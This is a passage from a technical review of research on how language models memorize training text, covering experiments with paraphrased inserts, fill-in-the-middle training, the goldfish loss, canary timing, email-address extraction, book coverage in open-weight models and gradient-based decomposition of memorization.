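If a model links a detail to the text that reliably precedes it, changing the wording between copies should change what the model can recall. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Hubble models on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

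A likely reason is that the same sentence precedes Dora Sloan's university in every exact copy, so the model can predict the university from that sentence. When the wording varies, her name is a more reliable cue. Avoiding exact duplicates can therefore make personal information easier to retrieve for someone who knows only a name.

Varying the inserted text did not help models answer test questions. Wei and colleagues also inserted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, but the models still failed to answer the original questions. They inserted questions from another test, WinoGrande, in either multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank format. When they inserted questions as multiple choice and tested them as fill-in-the-blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A possible explanation is that biographies keep a distinctive name when paraphrased,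 while a test question may have no comparable cue, but the experiment does not test this.

### Filling in the middle

Some training objectives vary the context automatically. Fill-in-the-middle training, which developers use for code completion, cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle to the end. The model then predicts the middle with the text on both sides as context.

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared fill-in-the-middle training with ordinary left-to-right training. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, each on about 103 billion tokens from the same sources. The data included 33,720 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens each, split evenly into 12 groups. Every excerpt in a group appeared the same number of times, and this number ranged from 1 to 128 across the groups. For the fill-in-the-middle model, they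 cut and rearranged half of the web documents and every copy of the book excerpts, choosing new cut points for each copy.

They then gave both models 100 tokens from each of ten places in every excerpt and calculated the probability each model assigned to the next 32. The left-to-right model gave the true continuation a probability of at least 0.1 percent in 3,279 cases, compared with 2,230 for the fill-in-the-middle model. Both are about 1 percent of cases or less. But at 128 copies the fill-in-the-middle model was ahead, because its extraction rate kept rising steadily while the other model's levelled off.

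The comparison also depends on the length of the continuation. For a 32-token continuation to reach a probability of 0.1 percent, its tokens need an average probability (geometric mean) of 80.6 percent. For a 50-token continuation, they need 87.1 percent. Left-to-right training produced more continuations with very high probabilities, and fill-in-the-middle training produced more with moderate ones. The fill-in-the-middle model therefore needed more copies to overtake the left-to-right model on longer continuations.

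The two models sometimes differed widely on individual passages. After 128 copies, the left-to-right model gave one passage of prose a probability of 0.59, and the fill-in-the-middle model gave it 0.0006. For a passage from a colour chart, the left-to-right model's probability was 0.0002 and the fill-in-the-middle model's was 0.20.

Von Arx and Dieudonné attribute the pattern to context. In left-to-right training, the model learns each token after the same preceding text, which concentrates probability on one long continuation. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts the text in different places, which spreads the learning over many partial reconstructions. This explanation is plausible but not fully established, because the researchers didn't trace which tested passages had served as the middle part. The fill-in-the-middle model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text from left to right,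 with a perplexity of 27.0 on Wikipedia articles compared with 25.3 for the left-to-right model. This may have prevented it from reproducing some long continuations.

Even after fill-in-the-middle training, recall depended mainly on the text before a passage. Replacing that text with an unrelated excerpt reduced recall much more than replacing the text after the passage.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

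A more direct way to limit memorization is not to train the model on every token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which ignores a fixed share of tokens:

goldfish loss = −(sum of G_i × log-probability of token i) / (sum of G_i)

G_i is 0 for masked tokens, which the loss ignores, and 1 for all others. The model still receives masked tokens as context but gets no error signal for predicting them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess these tokens from general patterns it has learned.

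The mask has to be the same in every copy. If training masked a random 2 percent of tokens in each copy, each token in a text with 128 copies would still count toward the loss about 125 times. The method therefore computes a hash, a number determined by the preceding tokens, and uses it to decide whether to mask the next one.

Masking protects long passages much better than short ones. Suppose that a model assigns a probability of 1 to every trained token and 0.3 to each masked token. With 2 percent masking, a 500-token passage has about ten masked tokens, and the model reproduces it with a probability of about 6 in a million. A 50-token passage has about one masked token, so the probability is 30 percent.

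*Positional Fragility in LLMs* compared models trained with and without the goldfish loss on repeated book excerpts. After 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most 500-token continuations almost perfectly, with a Rouge-L score above 0.95. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. Rouge-L is the share of the original's tokens that appear in the output in the same order.

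Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the method at a much larger scale in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They trained Apertus, a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with 2 percent masking. They inserted book excerpts up to 128 times and found no general increase in verbatim memorization. Rouge-L was about 0.18 at every copy count, the same as for excerpts that neither model had trained on. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive loops, which can hide memorization, but random sampling gave the same result.

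This doesn't show how much the goldfish loss contributed, because no Apertus model was trained on the same data with the ordinary loss. The masked tokens alone can hardly explain the result. With 2 percent of tokens masked, a model that had memorized all the others should reproduce about 50 tokens on average before it reaches a masked one. But after 128 copies, the longest exact match in the 70-billion-parameter model's output averaged only about six.

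Apertus might have retained little of these excerpts even with the ordinary loss. Its 128 copies, spread over the first 9 trillion tokens, have a density of 0.014 copies per billion tokens, less than half that of 16 copies in Hubble's larger corpus. The larger Apertus model also had a peak learning rate one-fortieth of Hubble's and batches four to eight times as large. However, larger models usually memorize more. The tests measured only generated text, so they could have missed an increase in the likelihood the model assigned to the excerpts.

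The goldfish loss is least reliable for text that circulates in many slightly different versions. Of 10,672 inserted excerpts, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Other versions of these texts appear throughout the training data. A different line break changes the hash, so a token masked in one version can count toward the loss in another.

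Among the most strongly memorized 5 percent of excerpts, those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens scored higher than those inserted in the next 3 trillion. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Hubble's timing runs, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets of excerpts may differ in difficulty. Training also used only about a third of the data prepared for the later stage, so the later excerpts may have appeared fewer times than planned.

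### Timing in fine-tuning

The canary experiments give clearer evidence on timing. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each bank canary, with hidden codes, in the first, middle or last fifth of fine-tuning. They used either a constant learning rate or one that falls along a cosine curve. The table gives median exposures:

| Placement of the copies | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
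|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

Late copies thus left the strongest memory when the learning rate was constant and almost none when it fell during training. The falling rate started at twice the constant rate. If it ended near zero, it averaged only about a fifteenth of the constant rate over the last fifth of training, too low for the model to learn much from a copy. This agrees with the search experiments by Xu and colleagues.

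The screenshot experiments help separate learning from forgetting. Each canary had two copies, and the researchers measured exposure 16 to 23 updates after the second one, wherever it fell in training. With a falling learning rate, exposure was still lower for canaries inserted later in all four models. Since the models had about the same time to forget each canary, the difference must come from how much they learned from each copy.

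With a constant learning rate, exposure was higher for later copies even at this equal delay. This comes close to testing in isolation whether models memorize text more readily as they train, at least for fine-tuning. But by the time they saw the later copies, the models had also trained on more of the other canaries, which can itself raise exposure.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with a falling learning rate, two copies 125 updates apart gave higher exposure than two copies 16 updates apart. The spacing itself may not be the cause, because the wider gap also put the first copy at a higher learning rate.

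Exposure rose quickly with the number of copies. With copies spread over the whole run and a constant learning rate, median exposure for bank canaries was 3.95 after 4 copies, 8.90 after 8 and 13.29 after 16. Even after 16 copies, a 32-billion-parameter screenshot model produced the exact code in only 73 of 216 cases, although it ranked the true code first in 199. These copy counts don't carry over to pretraining, because the bank and screenshot experiments used batches of only 32 examples.

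### Canaries that strengthen other canaries

A canary's exposure also depends on which other canaries are in the run. When all the canaries in the financial-table task had four copies, the median exposure was 1.07, about what a model would score without training on them. When canaries with four copies shared a run with others that had 16, 64 or 256, their median rose to the maximum of 13.29. An auditor could therefore find four copies harmless in one run and enough for the model to memorize a secret in another.

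This differs from the spillover between scientific papers in the OLMo 2 experiment. Learning the format of the canaries makes all codes in that format more likely, but doesn't favour the true code over the other 9,999. Something must have helped the model link particular codes to particular prompts.

The mixed runs had 2,720 canary examples in total instead of 128, so the comparison can't show whether the other canaries' copy counts or the larger total caused the difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore ran a test that changed only the order. They trained Qwen3-4B on 64 canaries with eight copies each, and placed the copies of 64 other canaries so that they ended either shortly before or shortly after the first group. Exposure was higher with the "before" order than with the "after" order for 86 percent of the first group, by a median of 4.77. Without the second group, the median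 exposure was in between, so earlier canaries may help memorization and later ones may interfere with it.

Familiarity with the format alone does not seem to be enough. In a single run, the researchers replaced the earlier group with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure in the first group was 1.16, compared with 7.21 after the repeated canaries and 1.91 with no other canaries. The model may have to memorize some links between prompts and codes before it gets better at memorizing new ones. That would resemble the meta-memorization that Nguyen and colleagues found with random sequences, but one run is weak evidence for this explanation.

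The lack of interference between Hubble's groups of inserted texts doesn't necessarily contradict these results. All the biographies belonged to the same group, so that test can't show whether biographies with a shared template help the model to memorize one another. Hubble's inserted texts also made up less than 0.1 percent of its training data, compared with about 10 percent for the canaries in the mixed runs.

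### Later text that makes earlier text extractable

Text that a model is trained on after the last copy of a secret can still affect whether it reproduces the secret. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted once each. They prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text at ten points during training and searched its output for the addresses.

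Some addresses could not be extracted at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them, but could be at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization. Late in training, it accounted for more newly extracted addresses than immediate memorization did.

The researchers suspected that some email addresses became extractable because later training text contained parts of the same names. For each of 177 such addresses, they went back to the checkpoint before it became extractable, removed the later text that overlapped with the name in the address, and resumed training from there. Only 10 of the addresses then became extractable.

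Some of these addresses might have stopped being extractable after any change to the data. When the researchers repeated the training for four addresses with fresh text, the address was not extractable in 64 percent of trials on average. Removing the overlaps prevented extraction 94 percent of the time. The difference suggests that the overlaps contribute to memorization, although four addresses are too few for a precise comparison.

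The mechanism is less clear than for visible canaries. Later text with the same names produces similar keys, so it may strengthen an address that the model had stored too weakly to output. The later text may also teach the model how such addresses are formed, so it can guess one like john.mccarthy@gmail.com from its parts. Training a model on the later text but never on the address would help distinguish storage from guessing.

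Adding addresses to the data and fine-tuning again from the start also made more of the existing addresses extractable. In one comparison, Borkar and colleagues extracted over seven times as many addresses from one tenth of the set when the model had trained on the whole set as when it had trained on that tenth alone. This resembles the effect of adding more canaries.

Removing addresses could expose others too. When the researchers deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again, the same prompts produced new ones. They had to repeat this four times before new addresses stopped appearing. The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities. Under greedy decoding, deleting the address that a prompt used to produce may let the next most likely one appear.

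## Observing trained models: repeated, rare and reconstructed text

Researchers can also study memorization in models whose training data nobody manipulated. If the corpus is public, they count how often a passage occurs in it and check whether the model can complete the passage. This takes much less compute than training a treated and a control model, and it covers ordinary text at its natural frequencies. But nobody assigned those frequencies at random, so the copy count alone may not explain why a model can reproduce a passage.

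### The log-linear trend

The best-known estimate comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which reported tests of GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Because a random sample of the Pile would contain very little highly duplicated text, the researchers divided sequences into narrow ranges of copy count, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 sequences of each length from every range. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and counted the sequence as extractable if greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly.

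The extractable share grew with the logarithm of the copy count, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Model size and prompt length had similar effects. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 points, and lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's share from 33 to 65 percent.

This gradual rise is compatible with the sudden transitions in insertion experiments if different passages need very different numbers of copies. Suppose each passage abruptly becomes extractable at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 copies. Each doubling of the number of copies then makes another 15 percent of the passages extractable.

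As a control, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sequences, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The control is imperfect because a text with hundreds of copies in the Pile may well occur in GPT-2's corpus too.

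The effect of model size also appeared in other model families, but the effect of duplication was less regular. T5, a family of models that learn to fill in deleted words, completed at least 6.2 percent of sequences with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1 percent of those with 159 to 196. The sequences in the first group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

Removing repeated 50-token strings before training reduced the share of sequences memorized from 3.6 percent to 1.2 percent among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It did not help for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because the filter had missed near-copies. Meta's OPT models, whose deduplicated corpus partly overlaps with the Pile, memorized far less of it. Even the 66-billion-parameter version memorized a smaller share than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million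 parameters.

The slope of the trend therefore doesn't carry over from one training corpus to another. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports much lower extraction rates for a recent model, OLMo 3. The researchers grouped prompts by how often the source text occurs in the model's training data, and the rates for the three groups ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 percent.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

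An extraction rate treats a Bible verse, a list of consecutive numbers and a rare court opinion alike. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, separated them. They used a complete list of the sequences from which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, produce the next 32 exactly, and sorted these with simple rules:

- **Recitation** is the exact output of a sequence with more than five copies in the corpus. One example is a verse from the New American Standard Bible with 175 copies.
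- **Reconstruction** is the output of a sequence that follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, such as the numbers from 181 to 202. This list occurs only twice in the corpus, but a model that can count doesn't need to have stored it.
- **Recollection** covers everything else. Examples include a description of the Israeli settlement of Revava, with two copies, and a passage from a court opinion, with five.

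| Parameters | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Recollected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 12 billion | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, recitation grew about fourfold and recollection nearly fourteenfold, while reconstruction less than doubled. Small models can already continue simple patterns, and large models mainly do better on rare text. Recollection also grew fastest during the training of the 12-billion-parameter model. Prashanth and colleagues describe a sudden rise in the share of reconstruction near the end of training, but in their counts it is about 3 percent both before and after.

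They fitted a separate logistic regression to each category to find out what predicts memorization. The inputs included the number of copies, the frequency of the individual tokens, how well the text compresses, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. In all three categories, models were more likely to memorize sequences with predictable continuations. For recitation and recollection, an unpredictable prompt also made memorization more likely, probably because an unusual opening, unlike a common one, leads to only one continuation.

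Rare tokens made recollection less likely. Additional copies made it more likely, but had little effect beyond five. This seems to contradict the log-linear trend, which continues up to 900 copies. A likely reason is that the regressions also include the trained model's perplexity on each sequence. Training on more copies lowers perplexity, so perplexity may account for much of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to the number of copies.

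Separate regressions for the three categories predicted memorization better overall than a single regression or a division selected by computer search. They did worse on recollection, where many of the sequences they predicted were memorized were not.

Recollection covers whatever fits neither of the other two categories, yet many of its examples resemble them. Much of the recollected code is a template that the rules for patterns didn't cover. The prose is often legal or religious. One passage from the Gospel of Luke has only four exact copies, but the Bible exists in many translations, so the model has surely seen the passage far more often in slightly different words. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) also suggests that the boundaries are blurred. Its classifiers did better when reconstruction and recollection formed one class than with several four-way divisions, although fewer classes are also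 easier to tell apart.

### Apparent memorization of rare text

If a model can memorize a passage from a single occurrence, then removing duplicates can't fully protect private information. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Of the memorized sequences in their sample, 94 percent occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, or about 29 times over the whole run. They read through the remaining 6 percent and found four kinds:

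| Kind | Share | Why the model can complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the part that varies |
| Variation | 21% | The corpus has other versions with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a numbered or repeating sequence |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns in a way that the prompt specifies |

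A software licence with a new copyright holder is an example of the first kind. The exact string may occur only once, but if the holder's name is in the prompt, the model only has to continue a text that appeared thousands of times in its training data. In all four kinds, either the search had missed near-copies or the model did not need to memorize the particular sequence.

The annotation covers only sequences that the model could reproduce within the sample, so it can't rule out that the model memorized a few rare passages from one presentation. It is consistent with the same researchers' controlled test, in which one presentation produced only short stretches of exact recall. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* had already reported that the infrequent sequences its largest model reproduced tended to be easy to complete.

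### Removing every exact copy

Removing text from the training data and retraining tests more directly whether the exact copies were necessary. Liu and colleagues did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The retrained models still produced about 40 percent of the completions. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the test in 2025 with a larger corpus. The researchers chose 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 1B could continue for 25 tokens after a 25-token prompt. They replaced all training text that contained an exact copy and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The new model still completed 74.4 percent of the sequences.

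Many of the sequences were software licences, such as the Apache License, or standard website text, such as an invitation to search for relatives on Ancestry. A sequence that begins with the year and name in a copyright notice has few exact copies but a huge number of near-copies. The larger share in the second experiment may therefore reflect the choice of sequences, or a corpus with more near-copies, and needn't mean the model generalized better.

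Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing text more aggressively. After the exact removal, they had found near-copies in the training data for every surviving sequence they checked. When they deleted all passages that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1 percent of the completions survived, and these were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage without overlapping text in its training data.

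An insertion experiment measured how much near-copies contribute. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted ten copies of a sequence and changed some tokens in each. They then calculated a membership score, as in the Hubble experiments:

| Inserted text | Membership score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced (about a third) | 0.68 |
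| One exact copy | 0.59 |

Ten copies of a passage with a third of their tokens changed led to stronger memorization than one exact copy. Counting only exact matches can miss nearly all of the text from which a model memorized a passage.

Reproduction can still be good evidence of memorization, despite the removal experiments. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* argues that training on a near-copy of a passage should count as training on the passage itself, and that researchers should compare how often a model reproduces training text and similar text it can't have seen. For Wikipedia, they can use entries written after the model's training data were collected. OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54 percent of training passages for 10 tokens and did so about a quarter as often for new passages, so roughly 24 percent of its apparent extractions at this length were ordinary prediction.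 The removal experiments used continuations of 25 tokens, which are harder to guess but still half the usual length.

### A comparison over time

Comparing a trained text with a new one works only if the two are equally difficult. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, relaxed this requirement with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They compared how much the model's predictions improved on texts it had just trained on with how much they improved on held-out texts over the same period:

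effect = (trained texts at a later checkpoint − trained texts just before training on them) − (held-out texts at the later checkpoint − held-out texts at the earlier one)

Each term is an average log-probability. For example, suppose the average for the trained texts rises from −2.50 to −2.40 nats per token, while the average for the held-out texts rises from −2.60 to −2.54. The estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 nats per token. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would overstate the effect as 0.14, because the held-out texts were harder to predict from the start.

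The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that the model would have improved by the same amount on both groups if it had trained on neither. The groups can differ in difficulty by a constant amount, but not in how quickly the model gets better at them. If the trained group contained more code, for instance, and the model was improving rapidly at code in general, the estimate would count that improvement as memorization. Pythia's developers shuffled the data, so such a difference is unlikely in averages over many texts. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

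Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 100 texts from every 1,000 updates, along with 2,000 held-out texts, and scored all of them at checkpoints 1,000 updates apart. This gave a grid for each model, showing when the model trained on each group of texts and how much of the effect remained at each later checkpoint.

The effect just after a presentation was larger early in training and shrank as the learning rate fell. After each presentation, the effect faded and levelled off about 25,000 updates later. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing measurable. At the last checkpoint analyzed, many groups presented early in training no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the most recently presented groups showed the largest. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from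 the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model.

This result agrees with Hubble's timing runs, although here nobody chose which texts came late in training. Pythia's developers had earlier found that a text's position in the training order made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the findings differ because the studies used different measures and statistical methods.

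The main analysis ends at update 95,000 of 143,000, when the models had passed over the deduplicated corpus once. They then trained on about half of it again, so the last column of the grid doesn't describe the finished models, and a text that occurs once in the corpus may have been presented to them twice. With only 100 texts per group, the method could easily miss effects as small as the one in the OLMo 2 experiment. Because it subtracts what the model could already predict, it measures the effect of one more presentation, not the total effect of all earlier copies.

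The recency effect also complicates the log-linear trend. If copies are scattered at random over training, a text with one copy has a 10 percent chance of appearing in the last tenth of the run. With 10 copies the chance is 65 percent, and with 50 it is over 99 percent. Highly duplicated texts are therefore also more likely to have appeared recently. An observer who knows only the total count can't separate the two effects, though an experimenter can by changing where the copies appear.

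### Books in open-weight models

The studies so far average over many texts, which can hide extreme cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measured memorization book by book, for 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers sampled about half of the books at random and chose the rest, including works by authors who had sued Meta.

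They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, prompted the model with 50 tokens and counted the next 50 as extracted if their probability was at least 0.1 percent. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from almost nothing to almost everything:

| Book | Coverage |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
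| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Under 0.4% |

Yet the same model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 percent. The figures also depend on the prompt, since coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

The researchers also tried to generate all of *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable one at the end. The result matched the 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1.

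The method passed a test on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1 percent threshold. The threshold is very strict. Using a comparison book that the model had never seen, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that probabilities as low as 10^−27 to 10^−21 for 50 tokens can be evidence of memorization, although nobody could extract such a passage by sampling.

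Models of similar size also differed on the same book. DeepSeek V1 67B covered 3.9 percent of *The Alchemist* and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1 percent chance of producing made up 91 percent of *Harry Potter*, compared with 25 percent for the older Llama 1 65B. The companies haven't published how often each book or its excerpts occurred in their data, so these comparisons can't show whether the differences came from more copies, a different training schedule or something else.

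Popular books usually had high coverage, partly because they are often quoted. The seven largest models all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain well-known lines that many websites repeat. A model can reproduce parts of a book without training on the book itself. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and the only parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it reproduced were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

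### Copies or fame

A famous sentence has many copies, but it may also be easier to predict for other reasons, such as the thousands of pages that discuss or imitate it. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) tried to separate the effect of exact copies from these other reasons, using sentences of 10 to 16 words whose exact copies can be counted in the training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Most came from the middle of six classic novels, and a smaller set were famous lines, such as the openings of novels.

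Nik Khah first tested whether OLMo 2 1B assigned a lower loss to real sentences than to comparison sentences that did not occur in the corpus, most of them real sentences with one word changed:

| Copies in OLMo 2's corpus | Membership score |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

The score did not rise with the number of copies, up to nearly 1,000. Even the scores above 0.5 in the first three rows are weak evidence of memorization. Models assigned a higher probability to the original than to its edited version in over 90 percent of pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token, because the author's word was the better choice. This was true whether the original had one copy or a hundred. Hubble's paraphrase test avoided this problem because the researchers chose at random which version to insert.

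Nik Khah then scored 747 sentences with both OLMo 2 and Pythia to hold the sentence itself constant. If a sentence is more common in one model's training corpus, that model should assign it the lower loss. Within each novel, this tendency was very weak. For models with about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, and copies explained less than 1 percent of the variation.

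The correlation of −0.94 between novels is limited evidence of memorization because it rests on only six books, and one model family may just be better at predicting Melville's prose than the other. The correlation was also weaker in larger models, at −0.49, whereas memorization normally increases with model size. The famous lines are common in both corpora, so comparing them couldn't show whether memorization explained the correlation.

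Copy density may explain why these results seem to conflict with Hubble, where 256 copies made a passage perfectly detectable. OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so 100 copies amount to 0.025 copies per billion tokens. This is close to the density of 16 copies in Hubble's larger corpus, where the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 on passages from little-read books. The famous lines have a density of about 0.3, which is between the densities of 64 and 256 copies in Hubble, where the scores were 0.73 and 1.00. The match is only approximate because Hubble's passages were much longer than a sentence and had different comparison texts.

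## Tracing gradients through training: why some texts need repetition

Pythia reproduces some passages that occur only a few times in its training data but fails to reproduce others that occur far more often. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why by splitting the change in a passage's loss at individual updates into contributions from the training examples in the batch, weight decay and momentum (the optimizer's running average of gradients). They conclude that highly duplicated passages depend on their copies because updates from other text keep overwriting them.

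### Dividing up a change in loss

At each update, the AdamW optimizer subtracts a vector from the model's weights. This vector is a sum with one part for each training example in the batch, one for momentum and one for weight decay. For a small update, the effect on a passage's loss is

change in loss = −(gradient of the passage · update)

where the dot stands for the dot product. The minus sign is there because the optimizer subtracts the update.

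The gradient changes as the weights move, so this formula is approximate for larger updates. It becomes exact if we use the average gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², and an update lowers w from 3 to 2. The gradient, 2w, falls from 6 to 4. Its average is 5, which is exactly how much the loss falls, from 9 to 4. Using the starting gradient would give a fall of 6. Eichin and colleagues estimate the average from 100 points along the line.

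Because the update is a sum, each part has its own dot product with the average gradient, and these add up to the whole change in loss. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the influence of each part is

influence = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's average gradient, update size is the length of the part, and alignment is the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1. A part lowers the passage's loss if its alignment is positive, raises it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero, even when the update is large.

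In a model with two weights, suppose that a passage's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and stays the same throughout. The gradient and all three updates below have a length of 0.5, so only alignment differs:

| Source of the update | Update subtracted from the weights | Alignment | Change in the passage's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the passage | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | −0.24 nats |
| Text A | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.28 | +0.07 nats |
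| Text B | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 0 |

Training on the copy strengthens the model's memory of the passage, and training on text A weakens it. After three updates from text A, only 0.03 of the 0.24 nats remain, so the model needs another copy every three or four updates to keep the passage memorized. Text B doesn't weaken the memory, however often it appears.

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) had proved the underlying identity for AdamW in *ExPLAIND*. When they added up the influences over the whole training of three small networks, the sums reproduced all of the networks' classifications.

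### Memorized and control passages in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues applied the method to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and described the 1-billion-parameter model in most detail. For each model, they chose four groups of 32 passages, each 64 tokens long. In two of the groups, the finished model could use the first 32 tokens of each passage to produce the last 32 exactly. One of these groups contained "recited" passages, which had more than five copies in the training data, and the other contained "recollected" passages, which had five or fewer. The two control groups covered the same ranges of copy counts, but the model could not complete their passages. The researchers left out code and repetitive text.

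Pythia's developers released checkpoints but not the optimizer state, so the researchers simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints. The batch contained 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data plus the passages under study. The results therefore show the effect a copy would have had at each checkpoint, not the effect of the actual copies during training.

| Group | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
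|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from update 256 onward |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero for most of training |
| Both control groups | About 0.18 | Near zero for most of training |

Recited passages were also the most sensitive to changes in the weights, and weight decay worked against them more than against recollected ones. In larger models, weight decay and training on other text weakened the memorization of passages less.

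Eichin and colleagues infer that other text affects recited passages the way text A does in the example, so the model needs repeated copies to repair the damage. They infer that it affects recollected passages the way text B does, so a few copies are enough. A theorem in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) supports the idea that later training overwrites repeated text. In a simplified model, every later update on other sequences lowers the score of the correct next token in the repeated sequence, and the score drops further the more the sequences activate the same neurons.

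Conflict between texts is common in ordinary training too. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much improvements on some tokens and deterioration on others cancel out. In models with up to 472 million parameters, the cancelled share rose from about 50 to 95 percent early in training, which cut the net improvement tenfold. Improvement slowed at around 5,000 updates, roughly when the losses of the Pythia passages also levelled off.

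Other text helped recited passages until about update 128, then began to oppose them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found similar reversals in a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Training on "dog" first helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals, but later hindered it while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. Other text may likewise first teach Pythia the common words in a recited passage and later push it towards more usual continuations.

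### Does overwriting explain the need for copies?

The measurements show that other text opposes recited passages, but this opposition could be a result of duplication rather than the reason these passages need it. If a passage's loss has stopped falling even though each new copy still lowers it, the updates between copies must raise it by the same amount. Any passage that a model keeps at a low loss through frequent copies will therefore face opposition. The duplicated controls fit this explanation, since the model failed to memorize them despite more than five copies, and other text hardly opposed them.

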